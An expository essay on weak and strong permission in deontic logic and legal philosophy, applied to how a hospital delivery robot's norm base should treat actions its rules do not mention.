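# Weak and Strong Permission in Robot Norms: Should a Robot Treat Unregulated Actions as Allowed or Forbidden?

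## Background: when a robot's rules say nothing about an action

An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it. The distinction comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. It matters for robots because a robot's rules never mention everything the robot can do, so its builder has to decide whether it should treat the remaining actions as allowed or forbidden.

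Consider a delivery robot on a hospital ward, with four rules:

- R1. Do not enter a room whose patient is asleep.
- R2. Deliver the medication on the nurse's list.
- R3. You may enter a sleeping patient's room to deliver urgent medication.
- R4. You may use the staff lift.

Hospitals already use robots of this sort. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the lift manufacturer Schindler has refitted a Swiss hospital so that robots can more easily move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste around it. Six delivery robots began work in two Moscow hospitals in March 2026. They bring medicines and dressings from the pharmacy and take samples to the laboratories, and by early July they had covered more than 2,000 kilometres, according to Российская газета's *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026).

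Each of the four rules is a norm, which is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often under a condition. The robot's norm base is the stored set of norms it consults before acting. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright identified several components of norms in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). Three are useful for describing the ward robot's rules. These are the norm's character (ought, may or must not), its content (the thing to do or leave undone) and its condition of application. R1 has the character "must not", the content "enter the room" and the condition that the patient is asleep. R4's only condition is that there is a lift to use.

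Suppose the robot meets a chair blocking the corridor. It could push the chair aside. It could also record a conversation through its microphone, or roll into the room of a patient who is awake. R1 to R4 don't cover any of these three actions. The actions are unregulated, meaning that the robot cannot derive their status from any norm in its norm base.

The gaps arise in different ways, though. No norm mentions chairs or recordings at all, whereas R1 covers entering rooms, but only when the patient is asleep. When the patient is awake, R1 does not apply, but that alone does not make entry permitted. A gap also differs from a conflict, in which the norms that apply to a case cannot all be followed. For example, if the nurse's list includes a routine dose for a sleeping patient, R2 requires the robot to deliver it and R1 forbids the robot to enter the room.

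An action is "unregulated" relative to a particular norm base. The hospital's privacy policy may well forbid the recording, but if nobody has entered that policy into the robot's norm base, the recording is unregulated for the robot. Current benchmarks for robots include both written and unwritten norms, sometimes about the same behaviour. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, has a case with an explicit rule, much like R1, that the robot must knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. The robot is then told to go and ask someone about dinner, and that person is in such a room. In *NormAct* (2026), avoiding private rooms is one of eleven task types, but the norm is unstated. The planner receives an ordinary goal, a view of the scene, a cue and a list of available actions. Separate evaluators check whether it reached the goal and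 whether it respected the norm.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The textbook treatment starts from one notion and defines the others by it. Write O*p* for "*p* is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, the definitions run:

- *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*.
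- *p* is optional when neither *p* nor its negation is obligatory: ¬O*p* and ¬O¬*p*.

Delivering the listed medication is obligatory, which is the same norm as saying that failing to deliver it is forbidden. Using the staff lift is permitted and optional, since the robot may take another lift instead.

Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, find these equivalences in the work of 14th-century philosophers, who modelled obligation on necessity and permission on possibility. Von Wright (1956) also built on them in *Deontic Logic*, a paper first published in 1951 that made the subject a branch of modern symbolic logic. He took permission as the one undefined notion and called an act forbidden if it is not permitted.

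The scheme has no category for unregulated actions. Every act is by definition obligatory, forbidden or optional, because "optional" means "neither obligatory nor forbidden". No norm obliges the robot to leave the chair where it stands, so leaving it is not obligatory, and moving it is therefore permitted. The same two steps make the recording permitted. But the first step assumes that an obligation missing from the norm base does not exist. R1 to R4 do not supply this premise, and anyone who accepts it has already chosen how the robot should treat gaps.

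Von Wright came to think the equation was wrong. In the preface to *Norm and Action*, he admitted to doubts about practically everything of importance in the early paper, including whether obligation and negation are enough to define permission.

### Weak and strong permission

He begins his argument against the equation by observing that nobody can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as people acquire skills and institutions change, and a law-giver may then have to consider whether to allow, say, the use of tobacco. Until then, the law-giver's norms do not cover the act. (A ward robot can acquire new acts overnight if a software update switches on a microphone that it did not use before.) For any given authority, then, some acts are subject to its norms and others are not, or not yet. The authority may command, permit or prohibit acts of the first sort. It has not forbidden those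 of the second sort, because it has never ruled on them, so an agent who does one breaks none of its rules.

An expressly allowed act and an overlooked act are both "permitted" in some sense. In *The Analysis of Norms*, these senses are called strong and weak permission. An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm". Roughly, strong permission means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, although von Wright added that it can also follow logically from other norms without the authority noticing. Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but the reverse does not hold. Only strong permission comes from a norm, since an act is weakly permitted whenever no norm forbids it.

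Later writers have kept the distinction and worded it more precisely. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) say that a code weakly permits an act when it does not prohibit it, and strongly permits an act when it explicitly states that the act is permitted. They also call weak permission "negative" and strong permission "positive". In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) use "permissive norm" only for a rule that yields strong permissions. On the ward, R3 and R4 are permissive norms.

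R4 is the simple case because it gives the robot a strong permission to use the staff lift and no other norm interferes. R3 gives a strong permission to enter a sleeping patient's room with urgent medication, provided that the robot treats R3 as an exception to R1, meaning that R3 removes some cases from the scope of that more general norm. R1 alone forbids every entry to such a room, and a forbidden act is not permitted in either the weak or the strong sense. Governatori and colleagues discuss a similar case, a building-site sign that bars entry to everyone except authorised personnel. They argue that the textbook equation can hardly account for such a sign, because its permission exists to create an exception to a prohibition.

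The definitions differ slightly on R2, though the difference has little effect on the delivery it requires. By von Wright's wording, delivering the listed medication is strongly permitted as well as obligatory, because it is subject to a norm and not forbidden. On the narrower definition, it is strongly permitted only if there is a permissive norm for it, or at least a principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

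Whether an action is unregulated also depends on what else follows from a norm. If R2 obliges the robot to bring a dose to the bedside, it seems that the robot may enter the room and open the door on the way. But permission for one action does not always extend to everything that action necessarily involves. Hilpinen and McNamara cite Roger Roseth, a 14th-century philosopher, who pointed out that a person can repent of a sin only by having sinned, yet permission to repent is not permission to sin. Similarly, urgent medication presupposes an urgent need, but R3 does not permit the robot to cause that need. A program that derives permissions from norms must therefore permit some consequences, such as opening the door, without permitting all of them. If the program only looks up the four norms, entering an awake patient's room remains unregulated.

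The actions involving the chair, the recording and the awake patient's room are therefore only weakly permitted, because the norm base neither forbids nor explicitly permits them. This does not yet determine whether the robot should go ahead.

### The two defaults

When a robot's rules don't cover an action, a permissive default counts it as permitted and a prohibitive default counts it as forbidden. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) calls these defaults "permissive closure" and "prohibitive closure", and identifies the first with von Wright's weak permission. The paper's system learns people's norms from what they say, so it needs one of these defaults for when a person has not yet said anything.

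| Unregulated action | Permissive default | Prohibitive default |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a chair that blocks the corridor | Permitted: the robot clears its way | Forbidden: the robot waits or calls for help |
| Recording a conversation | Permitted: the robot may store what patients say | Forbidden: the robot records nothing |
| Entering the room of a patient who is awake | Permitted: the robot makes its ordinary rounds | Forbidden: the robot stops at the door |

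Neither column gives the results a ward sister would want. The permissive default lets the robot record patients because nobody thought to write a norm against it. The prohibitive default prevents the recording but also keeps the robot out of ordinary rooms, which goes against the evident meaning of the norms. R1 would be unnecessary if all rooms were already closed to the robot, and R3 reads as an exception to a ban on sleeping patients' rooms in particular. Both were written on the assumption that the other rooms were open. Under a prohibitive default, R3 would let the robot carry an urgent dose to a sleeping patient, but the robot would have to stop outside the door of a patient who is awake and waiting for the same drug.

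R4 suggests the opposite assumption. No norm in the base forbids the staff lift, so under a permissive default the robot could have used it without R4. Perhaps whoever wrote R4 assumed that lifts are off limits unless someone says otherwise, or knew of a hospital rule that nobody had given the robot. Either way, these four norms already show signs of both defaults, and a longer list written by several people is unlikely to be more consistent.

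Adding a norm against recording or a permission to enter awake patients' rooms would fix those particular cases. But somebody has to think of each case first, and von Wright's point about listing acts implies that there will always be cases nobody has thought of. Olson and colleagues hold that a prohibitive default is better for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain information about a user, and a permissive default is better for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. The recording looks like a sensitive act by that standard. The chair is harder to classify, since it might be an empty visitor's chair or one that a patient leans on to get to the bathroom.

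The prohibitive default also needs a restriction. Suppose no norm permits the robot to move the chair and no norm permits it to leave the chair alone. If everything that lacks a permission is forbidden, both are forbidden and the robot cannot comply. *The Analysis of Norms* avoids this contradiction by applying the rule only to doing an act, so an act that is not permitted is forbidden and the agent may refrain from it. The permissive default does not have this problem, because permission to do something is compatible with permission not to do it. A builder who uses the restricted rule must decide which of the robot's behaviours count as refraining. Stopping and waiting is the obvious candidate, but a robot that stops in a narrow corridor is an obstacle.

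Both defaults resemble the inference of a traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable and concludes that none runs. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, which means treating anything one cannot derive from the stored information as false. Reiter (1977) introduced it in *On Closed World Data Bases* with an airline's list of flights. A permissive default applies the assumption to the robot's prohibitions, and a prohibitive default applies it to the permissions. Reiter warned that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline can have that knowledge of its own flights, but the people who write a ward robot's norms would need comparable knowledge of everything the robot might do, and of which actions they would forbid or allow.

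## Whether logic alone settles that what is not forbidden is permitted

A designer might answer that the permissive default needs no such knowledge, because on the textbook definition any action that no norm forbids is permitted, which leaves no default to choose. Legal philosophers have debated the same point for decades, because courts also face cases that no rule covers. *Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, gives an influential reply that applies almost unchanged to a robot's norm base.

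### What counts as a gap

Suppose that whether the ward robot may enter a room depends only on whether the patient is asleep and whether the robot is bringing urgent medication. These two facts give four possible cases (*n* facts give 2ⁿ). Apart from R2, the norms on entering rooms cover two of them.

| Patient | Purpose of the visit | Entering the room |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Urgent medication | R3 permits it |
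| Asleep | Anything else | R1 forbids it |
| Awake | Urgent medication | No norm applies |
| Awake | Anything else | No norm applies |

Alchourrón and Bulygin define a normative gap as a case for which the rules supply no solution, so the last two rows are gaps. Sucar examines their theory in detail in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho* and prefers a stricter definition, under which a case is a gap unless the rules settle both doing the action and leaving it undone. By that definition the first row is also a gap, because R3 lets the robot go in but doesn't settle whether it may stay outside.

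Under the looser definition, one more permission, covering the rooms of awake patients, would make the norms complete for this table. They would still not be closed, because a closed rule set has a solution for every action in every possible case, including those involving the chair and the microphone.

Some other problems look like gaps in the norms but have different causes. The robot may not know whether the patient is asleep. It may know that the patient is dozing but be unable to tell whether dozing counts as "asleep", because the word is vague. Or R1 may keep it out of a room that is filling with smoke. The norm base covers that case, but badly, because whoever wrote R1 overlooked a fact that ought to matter. Alchourrón and Bulygin give each of these problems its own name, and a rule about unregulated actions solves none of them.

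### The argument in steps

The argument starts from a distinction between norms and statements about norms. If the ward sister tells the robot "recording is forbidden", she sets a norm. A technician who reads the norm base and reports "recording is forbidden" is describing its contents, and the report is true or false.

Among norms, "permitted" and "not forbidden" are interchangeable. A sister who tells the robot that moving chairs is not forbidden has permitted it to move chairs. But when the technician reports that "the norm base does not forbid moving chairs", this can be true either because a norm permits it or because no norm covers it. So "the norm base forbids this" and "the norm base permits this" are not exact opposites, since both are false when no norm covers the action and both are true when the norms contradict each other.

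The maxim "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is a claim about rule sets, so it belongs with the technician's reports. Write N for everything that follows from the norm base, F*p* for the norm forbidding *p* and P*p* for the norm permitting it. The maxim then has two readings:

- With weak permission: if F*p* is not in N, then F*p* is not in N.
- With strong permission: if F*p* is not in N, then P*p* is in N.

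On the weak reading, the maxim is true of every norm base, even an empty one, because it means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, compares it to the remark that it is not raining if and only if it is not true that it is raining, which gives no information about the weather. Read this way, the maxim is compatible with any number of gaps in the norms.

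The strong reading is false of any norm base that has a gap, so it cannot fill the gaps. For example, the absence of a norm against moving the chair does not put a norm allowing it on the list. The strong reading holds only of rule sets that are already closed, so using it to prove that all rule sets are closed is circular. The designer's argument seems to work because the weak reading is certain, but the argument's conclusion depends on the strong one.

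Bulygin distinguishes the two kinds of permission by testing whether adding a prohibition creates a contradiction. If the hospital adds a norm against moving chairs, the norm base stays consistent, because the robot was free to move them only because no norm covered doing so. A new norm against using the staff lift, however, would contradict R4.

A shorter argument also shows that logic cannot settle the default. If "permitted" and "forbidden" were exact opposites, "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" and "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" would be contrapositives, and so logically equivalent. A proof of one would also prove the other, so it would support the prohibitive default just as well. *The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich 2017) reports a related point by the Polish philosopher Jan Woleński, that both maxims can be formalised as the same tautologies yet differ in content.

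### Raz's defence of closure

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz nevertheless held that the law has no gaps where it is silent. On his account, the law "conclusively" permits a person not to do something whenever it gives no conclusive reason to do it, meaning a reason that nothing cancels or outweighs. Closing rules are then true by virtue of their meaning, so no legislature has to enact them. Raz concluded that if one party claims a service from another and no law gives a right to it, the court should reject the claim.

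Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, accepts that the closing rule is true on Raz's definitions but denies that it can decide a case, because a tautology cannot turn an unregulated act into a regulated one. If judges have a duty to reject claims that no law supports, that duty must come from some enactment or practice, and legal systems differ on whether they impose it. Criminal law usually does, because modern codes bar punishment for an act that no law made a crime. In civil cases the parties have opposed interests, so finding for one means finding against the other. Navarro quotes the legal philosopher Arend Soeteman, who saw no reason why a judge must refuse compensation for every wrong that nobody had specifically forbidden in advance.

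Spector (2013), in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, defends Raz by arguing that Bulygin misreads legal statements as reports about norms. Spector takes them to be practical claims about what to do, and holds that on this reading Raz's closing rule is plainly a theorem of deontic logic. The objection has some force for a robot, which has to act as well as report. If there is no reason against moving the chair, it is hard to see how moving it could be wrong. But a search of the norm base can show only that the norm base contains no such reason. To conclude that none exists, the designer has to assume that the norm base contains every reason that matters, which is the total knowledge Reiter warned about.

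### Adding a closing rule

A rule set with gaps becomes closed only if someone adds a rule that closes it. Von Wright treated the permissive closing rule as a norm in its own right. In *The Analysis of Norms* he describes it as a permission covering all acts and omissions that the other norms do not forbid, and he notes that a body of norms may or may not include it. Navarro gives an example of one that does, Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which expressly permits whatever the law does not prohibit.

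In a 1991 passage quoted in Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, von Wright wrote that a law-giver could forbid everything not permitted, and that this was logically just as possible as permitting everything not forbidden, "even though perhaps less reasonable". He also mentioned a middle way, a rule that anyone who wants to do something unregulated must ask first.

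Žarnić thinks von Wright judged the prohibitive rule too favourably. The permissive rule fills the gaps in exactly one way, by permitting everything that the norms do not forbid, but there can be several ways to fill them under the prohibitive rule. Suppose that the robot must take a blood sample to laboratory A or laboratory B, and that the norm base contains nothing else about deliveries. No norm specifically permits delivery to either one. If the rule forbids both, the robot cannot carry out its order, so the rule must leave at least one of them unforbidden, and nothing determines which. Žarnić concludes that the prohibitive rule is irrational for a norm-giver who has a single ideal outcome in mind.

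Either-or orders are a real problem under a prohibitive default. Limiting the rule to doings, as von Wright did, does not remove the problem, because both deliveries are doings. But a designer can easily fix it by permitting delivery to each laboratory separately, so it is a reason to watch for such orders and hardly a reason to give up the default. Filling gaps in a unique way is also not much of a recommendation by itself. A system that permits everything and forbids nothing meets Žarnić's own standard of logical perfection, but a robot with that norm base would be unacceptable on a ward.

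### Rule sets without permissions

The permissive closing rule is itself a permission, so it assumes that permissions can be norms. The Polish scholars Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński denied this. In their view, which they called radical imperativism, a normative system consists of a finite set of basic obligations and whatever follows from them. It contains no permissive norms, and they saw no need for the concepts of weak and strong permission.

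The proposal simplifies the ward's norm base. It merges R3 into R1, which becomes "do not enter a room whose patient is asleep, except to deliver urgent medication", and removes R4, which modifies no prohibition. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross had already attacked permissive norms on similar grounds, holding that permissions only mark exceptions to obligations. Alchourrón and Bulygin answered Ross, but Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, finds their answers unsatisfactory and concludes that the distinction between weak and strong permission should also be abandoned unless someone gives better reasons for it.

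One reason comes from Raz, whom Bulygin quotes with approval. A permission can cancel existing reasons against an act, and also reasons that nobody has put forward yet. Suppose the facilities department later uploads a ban on robots in lifts. With R4 in the norm base, the software can detect a contradiction and ask a person to resolve it. Without R4, the ban takes effect and nobody learns that the ward had once decided otherwise. An obligations-only system could get the same result by forbidding the facilities department to issue such bans, but that norm would apply to the department, so the robot's norm base would have to start storing norms about who may write norms.

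Who is right matters little for the choice of default. A designer who accepts Opałek and Woleński's view can still give the robot the obligation "refrain from every act that is not on this list", which creates a prohibitive default without using any permissions. If the designer leaves that obligation out, the robot will probably behave as it would under a permissive default. In either case, somebody has decided how the robot treats unregulated actions. Ogleznev (2025), in *Interdefinability of Deontic Modalities in Non-Closed Normative Systems*, similarly objects that the textbook definition of permission lets theorists treat the law as closed although real legal systems have gaps and conflicts.

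### Citizens and public bodies

Legal systems apply both closing rules, but to different parties. Sir John Laws, a senior English judge, held that a citizen may do anything the law does not forbid, whereas a public body, notably the government, may do only what the law allows. Under Article 2 of the Czech constitution, citizens may likewise do whatever the law does not forbid, while the state may use its power only in the cases and ways that a law specifies.

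Legislatures can also change the rule for a particular body. English local authorities used to have only the powers that statutes gave them. The Localism Act 2011 gave them a "general power of competence", which moved them much closer to the position of a private person. The Act changed the rule without changing deontic logic, so the old rule must have been a matter of policy.

There is a case for treating a robot like a public body rather than a citizen. A ward robot, like a council or a statutory corporation, was set up for certain purposes, and the hospital that gives it its abilities can take them away. It also has power over people who did not choose it and may be unable to object, since it can enter their rooms, listen to them and block their way. Limits on government address much the same worry. When a public body goes beyond its powers, nobody has to show that a specific prohibition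 covered the act. That approach suits a robot because its builders could not foresee everything it might do.

The main reason to treat a robot like a citizen rather than a council is the number of actions it takes. A council's decisions can be listed by type, but a robot turns, pauses, beeps, reverses and nudges doors open thousands of times a day, and no list of powers will mention all of that. English law reduces this problem for public bodies by letting them do what is reasonably incidental to their express powers. A robot could have a similar rule, but it would then have to judge what is incidental. Rolling down the corridor to deliver a drug is clearly incidental, and moving a chair on the way might be, unless a patient needs it.

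On balance, a robot's actions toward people are more like those of a public body, which may do only what the law permits, and its ordinary movements are more like those of a citizen, who may do anything the law does not forbid. We cannot use these legal maxims to separate the two kinds of action, because the law assigns the maxims by type of party and the same robot performs both kinds.

### Natural liberty

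The citizen's closing rule is based on principle as well as convenience. Many liberal philosophers hold that people are free to act unless a justified rule forbids it, so anyone who interferes must justify doing so. This principle is known as natural liberty. Stanley Benn illustrated it in *A Theory of Freedom* (1988) with Alan, who sits on a public beach splitting pebbles. Betty may ask what he is doing, and he does not have to justify it to her, but she would have to justify handcuffing him or taking the pebbles away.

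The German philosopher Rainer Forst rejects this presumption in favour of liberty. He argues that people owe one another reasons for actions that affect others, so a liberty needs justification just as much as a restriction does. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, take Forst's worry to be that Alan's freedom needs no justification at all, which would bias morality towards liberty and against equality or justice.

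Gaus and Nichols reply that the presumption is modest. It makes Alan blameless if no rule forbids what he does, but it does not by itself give him a right that others keep out of his way. Important liberties, such as freedom of speech, come with that right and need a special justification. They also adapt an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, arguing that without natural liberty, nobody could do anything until it had moral approval.

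Gaus and Nichols ran experiments in which people were taught unfamiliar rules. The results indicate that people can learn either closing rule, which raises the question of which one a society should adopt. Gaus and Nichols favour natural liberty because open societies keep meeting situations that their existing rules do not cover, and people will explore those situations more effectively if they may try things without asking first.

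Benn's argument mostly does not carry over to robots. Alan has purposes of his own, and Betty wrongs him by frustrating them. A nurse who switches off the ward robot while it is pushing a chair may owe an explanation to the hospital or to a patient waiting for medicine, but on the usual view of robots she owes none to the machine. The liberty of the people the robot serves can carry over, however. If a patient would like the robot to fetch a magazine, a prohibitive default restricts the patient, who would be free to fetch it herself if she were well enough to walk. The robot's liberty extends only as far as hers, so it does not include entering the next patient's room at night, which she is not free to do either. Forst's demand also applies more often on a ward than on a beach, since most of the robot's actions affect someone.

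The argument from novelty is more promising, because it appeals to what a society learns rather than to what an agent is owed. New situations keep arising in hospitals, and builders learn little from a robot that stops at each one. But exploration is worthwhile when many people try different things, most mistakes stay small, and others can object before a bad practice spreads. A hundred robots with the same software and norm base are likely to try the same thing on the same day. The argument therefore supports a permissive default for actions that are easy to undo and that staff can see, such as choosing a new route to the pharmacy. It gives much less support to permitting recording by default, because patients may never learn that an experiment took place.

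Gaus and Nichols describe a case in which written rules allowed something that the players' unwritten code did not allow. In a one-day cricket match in February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made a six impossible. Officials held that the rules permitted it, but the uproar eventually drew in Australia's prime minister. Chappell had grown up with the game and could have known how people would react. A robot with a permissive default and only the written rules would lack that background.

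### Establishing that no prohibition exists

Under a permissive default, an action is allowed unless a prohibition exists, but whether one exists can be disputed. Governatori and Rotolo (2024) examine this question for criminal trials in *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure*. When neither the criminal code nor any precedent clearly establishes whether an act is weakly permitted, the judge must decide.

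They model the trial as a game in which prosecution and defence take turns putting forward rules. Both sides know some of the rules from the start, but others are known to only one side until it uses them. The prosecution has to prove that the accused did the act and that the law prohibits it. The act is weakly permitted if the defence succeeds, but not if the prosecution does. In their worked example, the prosecution can prove the act by a short chain of rules or a longer one. It wins if it uses the short chain. If it uses the longer one, it reveals a further fact that the defence can use in a counter-argument, and the prosecution loses. So the verdict on weak permission can depend on what the parties know and choose to say, even when the facts and the rules stay the same.

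Whether an act is weakly permitted also depends on the standard of proof. In their definition, an act is weakly permitted relative to a standard if its prohibition cannot be proved to that standard. If a prohibition can be proved by a preponderance of evidence but not beyond reasonable doubt, the act is weakly permitted only under the second standard. The more demanding standard therefore yields more weak permissions. The definition breaks down for very lax standards, such as a "scintilla" of evidence, because they can support both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. Failing to prove a prohibition then no longer separates permitted acts from the rest.

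Suppose a notice on the ward bans "photography and filming", and it is arguable whether this covers sound. A robot that ignores every doubtful prohibition will record sound, while one that obeys them all will not. Criminal courts require a prohibition to be clear before they apply it, to protect the accused from wrongful punishment. That reason does not apply when a robot decides beforehand whether to record, because the person at risk from a mistake is the patient. A trial also has a prosecutor to find the prohibition and argue for it. A robot searching its own norm base has nobody in that role unless the builder provides someone, for example by having the robot send doubtful cases to the hospital's privacy officer.

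## What an explicit permission does that silence does not

An explicit permission can settle such doubts in advance. If the hospital adds a norm that the robot may record sound in the pharmacy, nobody has to argue about whether the ban on photography and filming covers sound there. The robot may record either way, because if the ban does cover sound, the new norm is an exception to it.

### Exceptions, openings and limits

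R3 makes an exception to R1. Without it, the robot has to stay outside with the urgent dose under either default.

R4 makes no exception, so its effect depends on the default and on whether anyone later bans robots from lifts.

| Norms about the staff lift | Permissive default | Prohibitive default |
|---|---|---|
| None | Permitted | Forbidden |
| R4 only | Permitted | Permitted |
| A later ban only | Forbidden | Forbidden |
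| R4 and a later ban | Conflict | Conflict |

R4 allows the robot to use the lift under a prohibitive default. Under a permissive default, it changes no verdict until someone tries to forbid the lift. An engineer tidying the norm base could therefore delete R4 without noticing the loss, because every test would still give the same answer.

How well R4 protects the lift against a later ban depends on how the software resolves the conflict. If the newer norm always overrides the older one, R4 lasts only until someone uploads a ban. Governatori and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which an explicit permission prevents later prohibitions from holding at all, or from applying in particular contexts. To get that effect, the builder has to decide who may repeal R4.

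A permission can also trigger other norms, and sometimes whether they apply depends on the kind of permission. Governatori and Mullins give a tax example with three sections in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. Section 1 requires people who live in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year to pay tax there on their worldwide income. Section 2 exempts citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy, if they keep their fiscal residence at home. Section 3 requires anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and doesn't pay, to declare where they do pay. Section 3 therefore applies to people whom Section 1 never covered, whose permission not to pay is weak, but not to those with the explicit exemption. Ward staff might similarly want the robot to log every visit it makes under R3. Software that stores only the verdict "permitted" cannot apply such a norm, because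 it doesn't record why the action is permitted.

### Negative, static and dynamic permission

The logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre defined these effects precisely in input/output logic, which treats a set of norms as a device that takes in facts and puts out obligations. They write a conditional norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning "if *a*, then *x* ought to be the case". Call the robot's obligations and prohibitions G and its explicit permissions E:

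- R1, in G: (*asleep*, ¬*enter*)
- R2, in G: (*listed*, *deliver*)
- R3, in E: (*asleep* and *urgent*, *enter*)
- R4, in E: (*lift nearby*, *use lift*)

O(G, A) stands for everything that the norms in G make obligatory when the facts are A.

**Negative permission** is weak permission. Given A, *x* is negatively permitted if and only if ¬*x* is not in O(G, A), meaning that the norms do not oblige the robot to refrain from *x*. If the patient is awake and there is nothing to deliver, R1 and R2 don't apply. O(G, A) then contains no obligation to enter or to stay out, so both are negatively permitted.

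E does not occur in this formula, so deleting R3 and R4 leaves every negative permission unchanged. This is why R4 has no effect under a permissive default. The formula also makes permission depend on how well the software derives obligations. Olszewski and colleagues point out that a logic that yields fewer obligations yields more weak permissions. If the robot's software cannot work out that rolling over the threshold counts as entering, it will treat that movement as permitted even when the patient is asleep.

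**Static positive permission** is strong permission. Given A, *x* is statically permitted if and only if *x* is in O(G ∪ Q, A), where Q contains at most one norm from E. In other words, we treat a single permission as if it were an obligation, add it to the real obligations and see whether *x* follows. With R4 in Q and a lift nearby, "use lift" follows, so using the lift is statically permitted. Q can also be empty, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted, such as "deliver", which follows from R2 alone. No choice of Q yields "enter" when the patient is awake and there is nothing to deliver.

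Permissions are applied one at a time because permission for each of two actions does not imply permission to combine them. Olszewski and colleagues give the standard example of Alice, who is allowed to drink and allowed to drive but is not thereby allowed to drink and drive. This limit affects robots that plan ahead. Suppose a sleeping patient two floors up needs an urgent dose. R4 permits the lift and R3 permits the entry, but neither permits the two together. Under a prohibitive default, a planner that checks the whole plan as one action will find it forbidden, whereas one that checks each step will find every step permitted. Checking each step works here, but if another norm let the robot carry soiled linen, it would also let the robot take that linen in the staff lift, which the ward may not want. A builder who uses this method has to forbid such combinations expressly.

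Splitting a permission to do two things can be as risky as combining two permissions. In another of their examples, a medicine is safe only if the patient also takes a second one. Permission to give both should not imply permission to give the first alone, but it does in any logic that permits whatever follows from a permitted action.

The static test shows that R3 conflicts with R1. When the patient is asleep and the dose is urgent, R3 makes entry statically permitted, but R1 still outputs "do not enter", because in these logics a norm keeps applying when further facts are added. Makinson and van der Torre treat a code with such a conflict as inconsistent. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* gives explicit permissions priority and cuts back the obligations that contradict them. Olszewski and colleagues have a simpler repair, under which an action is obligatory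 only if the norms output it and no strong permission allows the opposite. This gives the intended result on the ward, where the duty to stay out lapses when the dose is urgent but stands when it is routine, because R3 does not apply to routine doses.

An action *x* has **dynamic positive permission** given *a* if adding a ban on *x* under *a* would make the norms forbid something they explicitly permit. Formally, *x* is dynamically permitted given *a* if and only if (*c*, ¬*z*) is in O(G ∪ {(*a*, ¬*x*)}) for some possible condition *c* and some *z* that is statically permitted under *c*. Using the lift is dynamically permitted because a ban on it would contradict R4.

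To apply the test to entering rooms, we first have to write the exception into R1, so that it reads "if the patient is asleep and the dose is not urgent, do not enter". Otherwise R1 and R3 already contradict each other, and every action passes the test. A ban on entering any room while carrying urgent medication would then contradict R3, because it would cover sleeping patients' rooms. Entering with urgent medication is therefore dynamically permitted, although no norm permits it when the patient is awake. A ban on entering awake patients' rooms would not contradict any norm, so the hospital could add it without a warning from the software.

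Dynamic permission is therefore a check for people who edit norms, and a robot should not use it to decide what to do. Entering with urgent medication is dynamically permitted only in the sense that a general ban would be too broad.

Olszewski and colleagues extended the definitions of negative and static permission to sixteen input/output logics. For seven of them, they proved that a set of rules can derive every static permission under the definition. They proved nothing similar for negative permission. Because negative permission comes from the absence of norms, a program would have to show that a prohibition cannot be derived. They left out dynamic permission because earlier methods for it fail in logics with a built-in consistency check.

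### Rules that block and rules that derive

Input/output logic defines permissions but leaves open how a programmer should write R3. Governatori and colleagues compare three kinds of permission in defeasible logic, where a defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a competing rule or an exception blocks it. Their example is a ban on private cars at weekends when air pollution is above a certain level:

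- *weekend*, *air pollution* ⇒ obligation not to use the car

The first kind, weak permission, needs no further rule. On a Tuesday the program fails to derive the obligation not to use the car, so using it is weakly permitted.

The second kind is a rule that only blocks, which logicians call a defeater:

- *weekend*, *emergency* ⇝ use the car

In an emergency, this rule stops the program from deriving the ban. It cannot be used to derive a conclusion of its own, so it never makes driving obligatory. This is an advantage over writing the exception as a second obligation. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rule that bans U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If the exception is an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must turn round. Similarly, if R3 were an obligation, the robot would have to enter the room even when a nurse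 was already at the door to take the dose from it.

The third kind is a rule that derives a permission:

- *emergency* ⇒ permission to use the car

This rule and the ban conflict, so the programmer should also state which is stronger. Governatori and colleagues rank the permission above the prohibition in an example from Australian credit law, where a licence permits what the law otherwise forbids. If nobody ranks the two rules, neither conclusion follows, so using the car is only weakly permitted.

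Governatori and colleagues see little difference between the second and third kinds, and count both as strong permission. In their view, only the deriving rule can contain an ordered list of permissions. As they read the US Copyright Act, an owner whose rights someone has infringed may claim actual damages or, as a second option, a sum fixed within statutory limits. Ward staff might similarly write "you may use the staff lift, or failing that the visitors' lift". The robot moves to the second permission when some norm forbids the first, for example during a fire drill.

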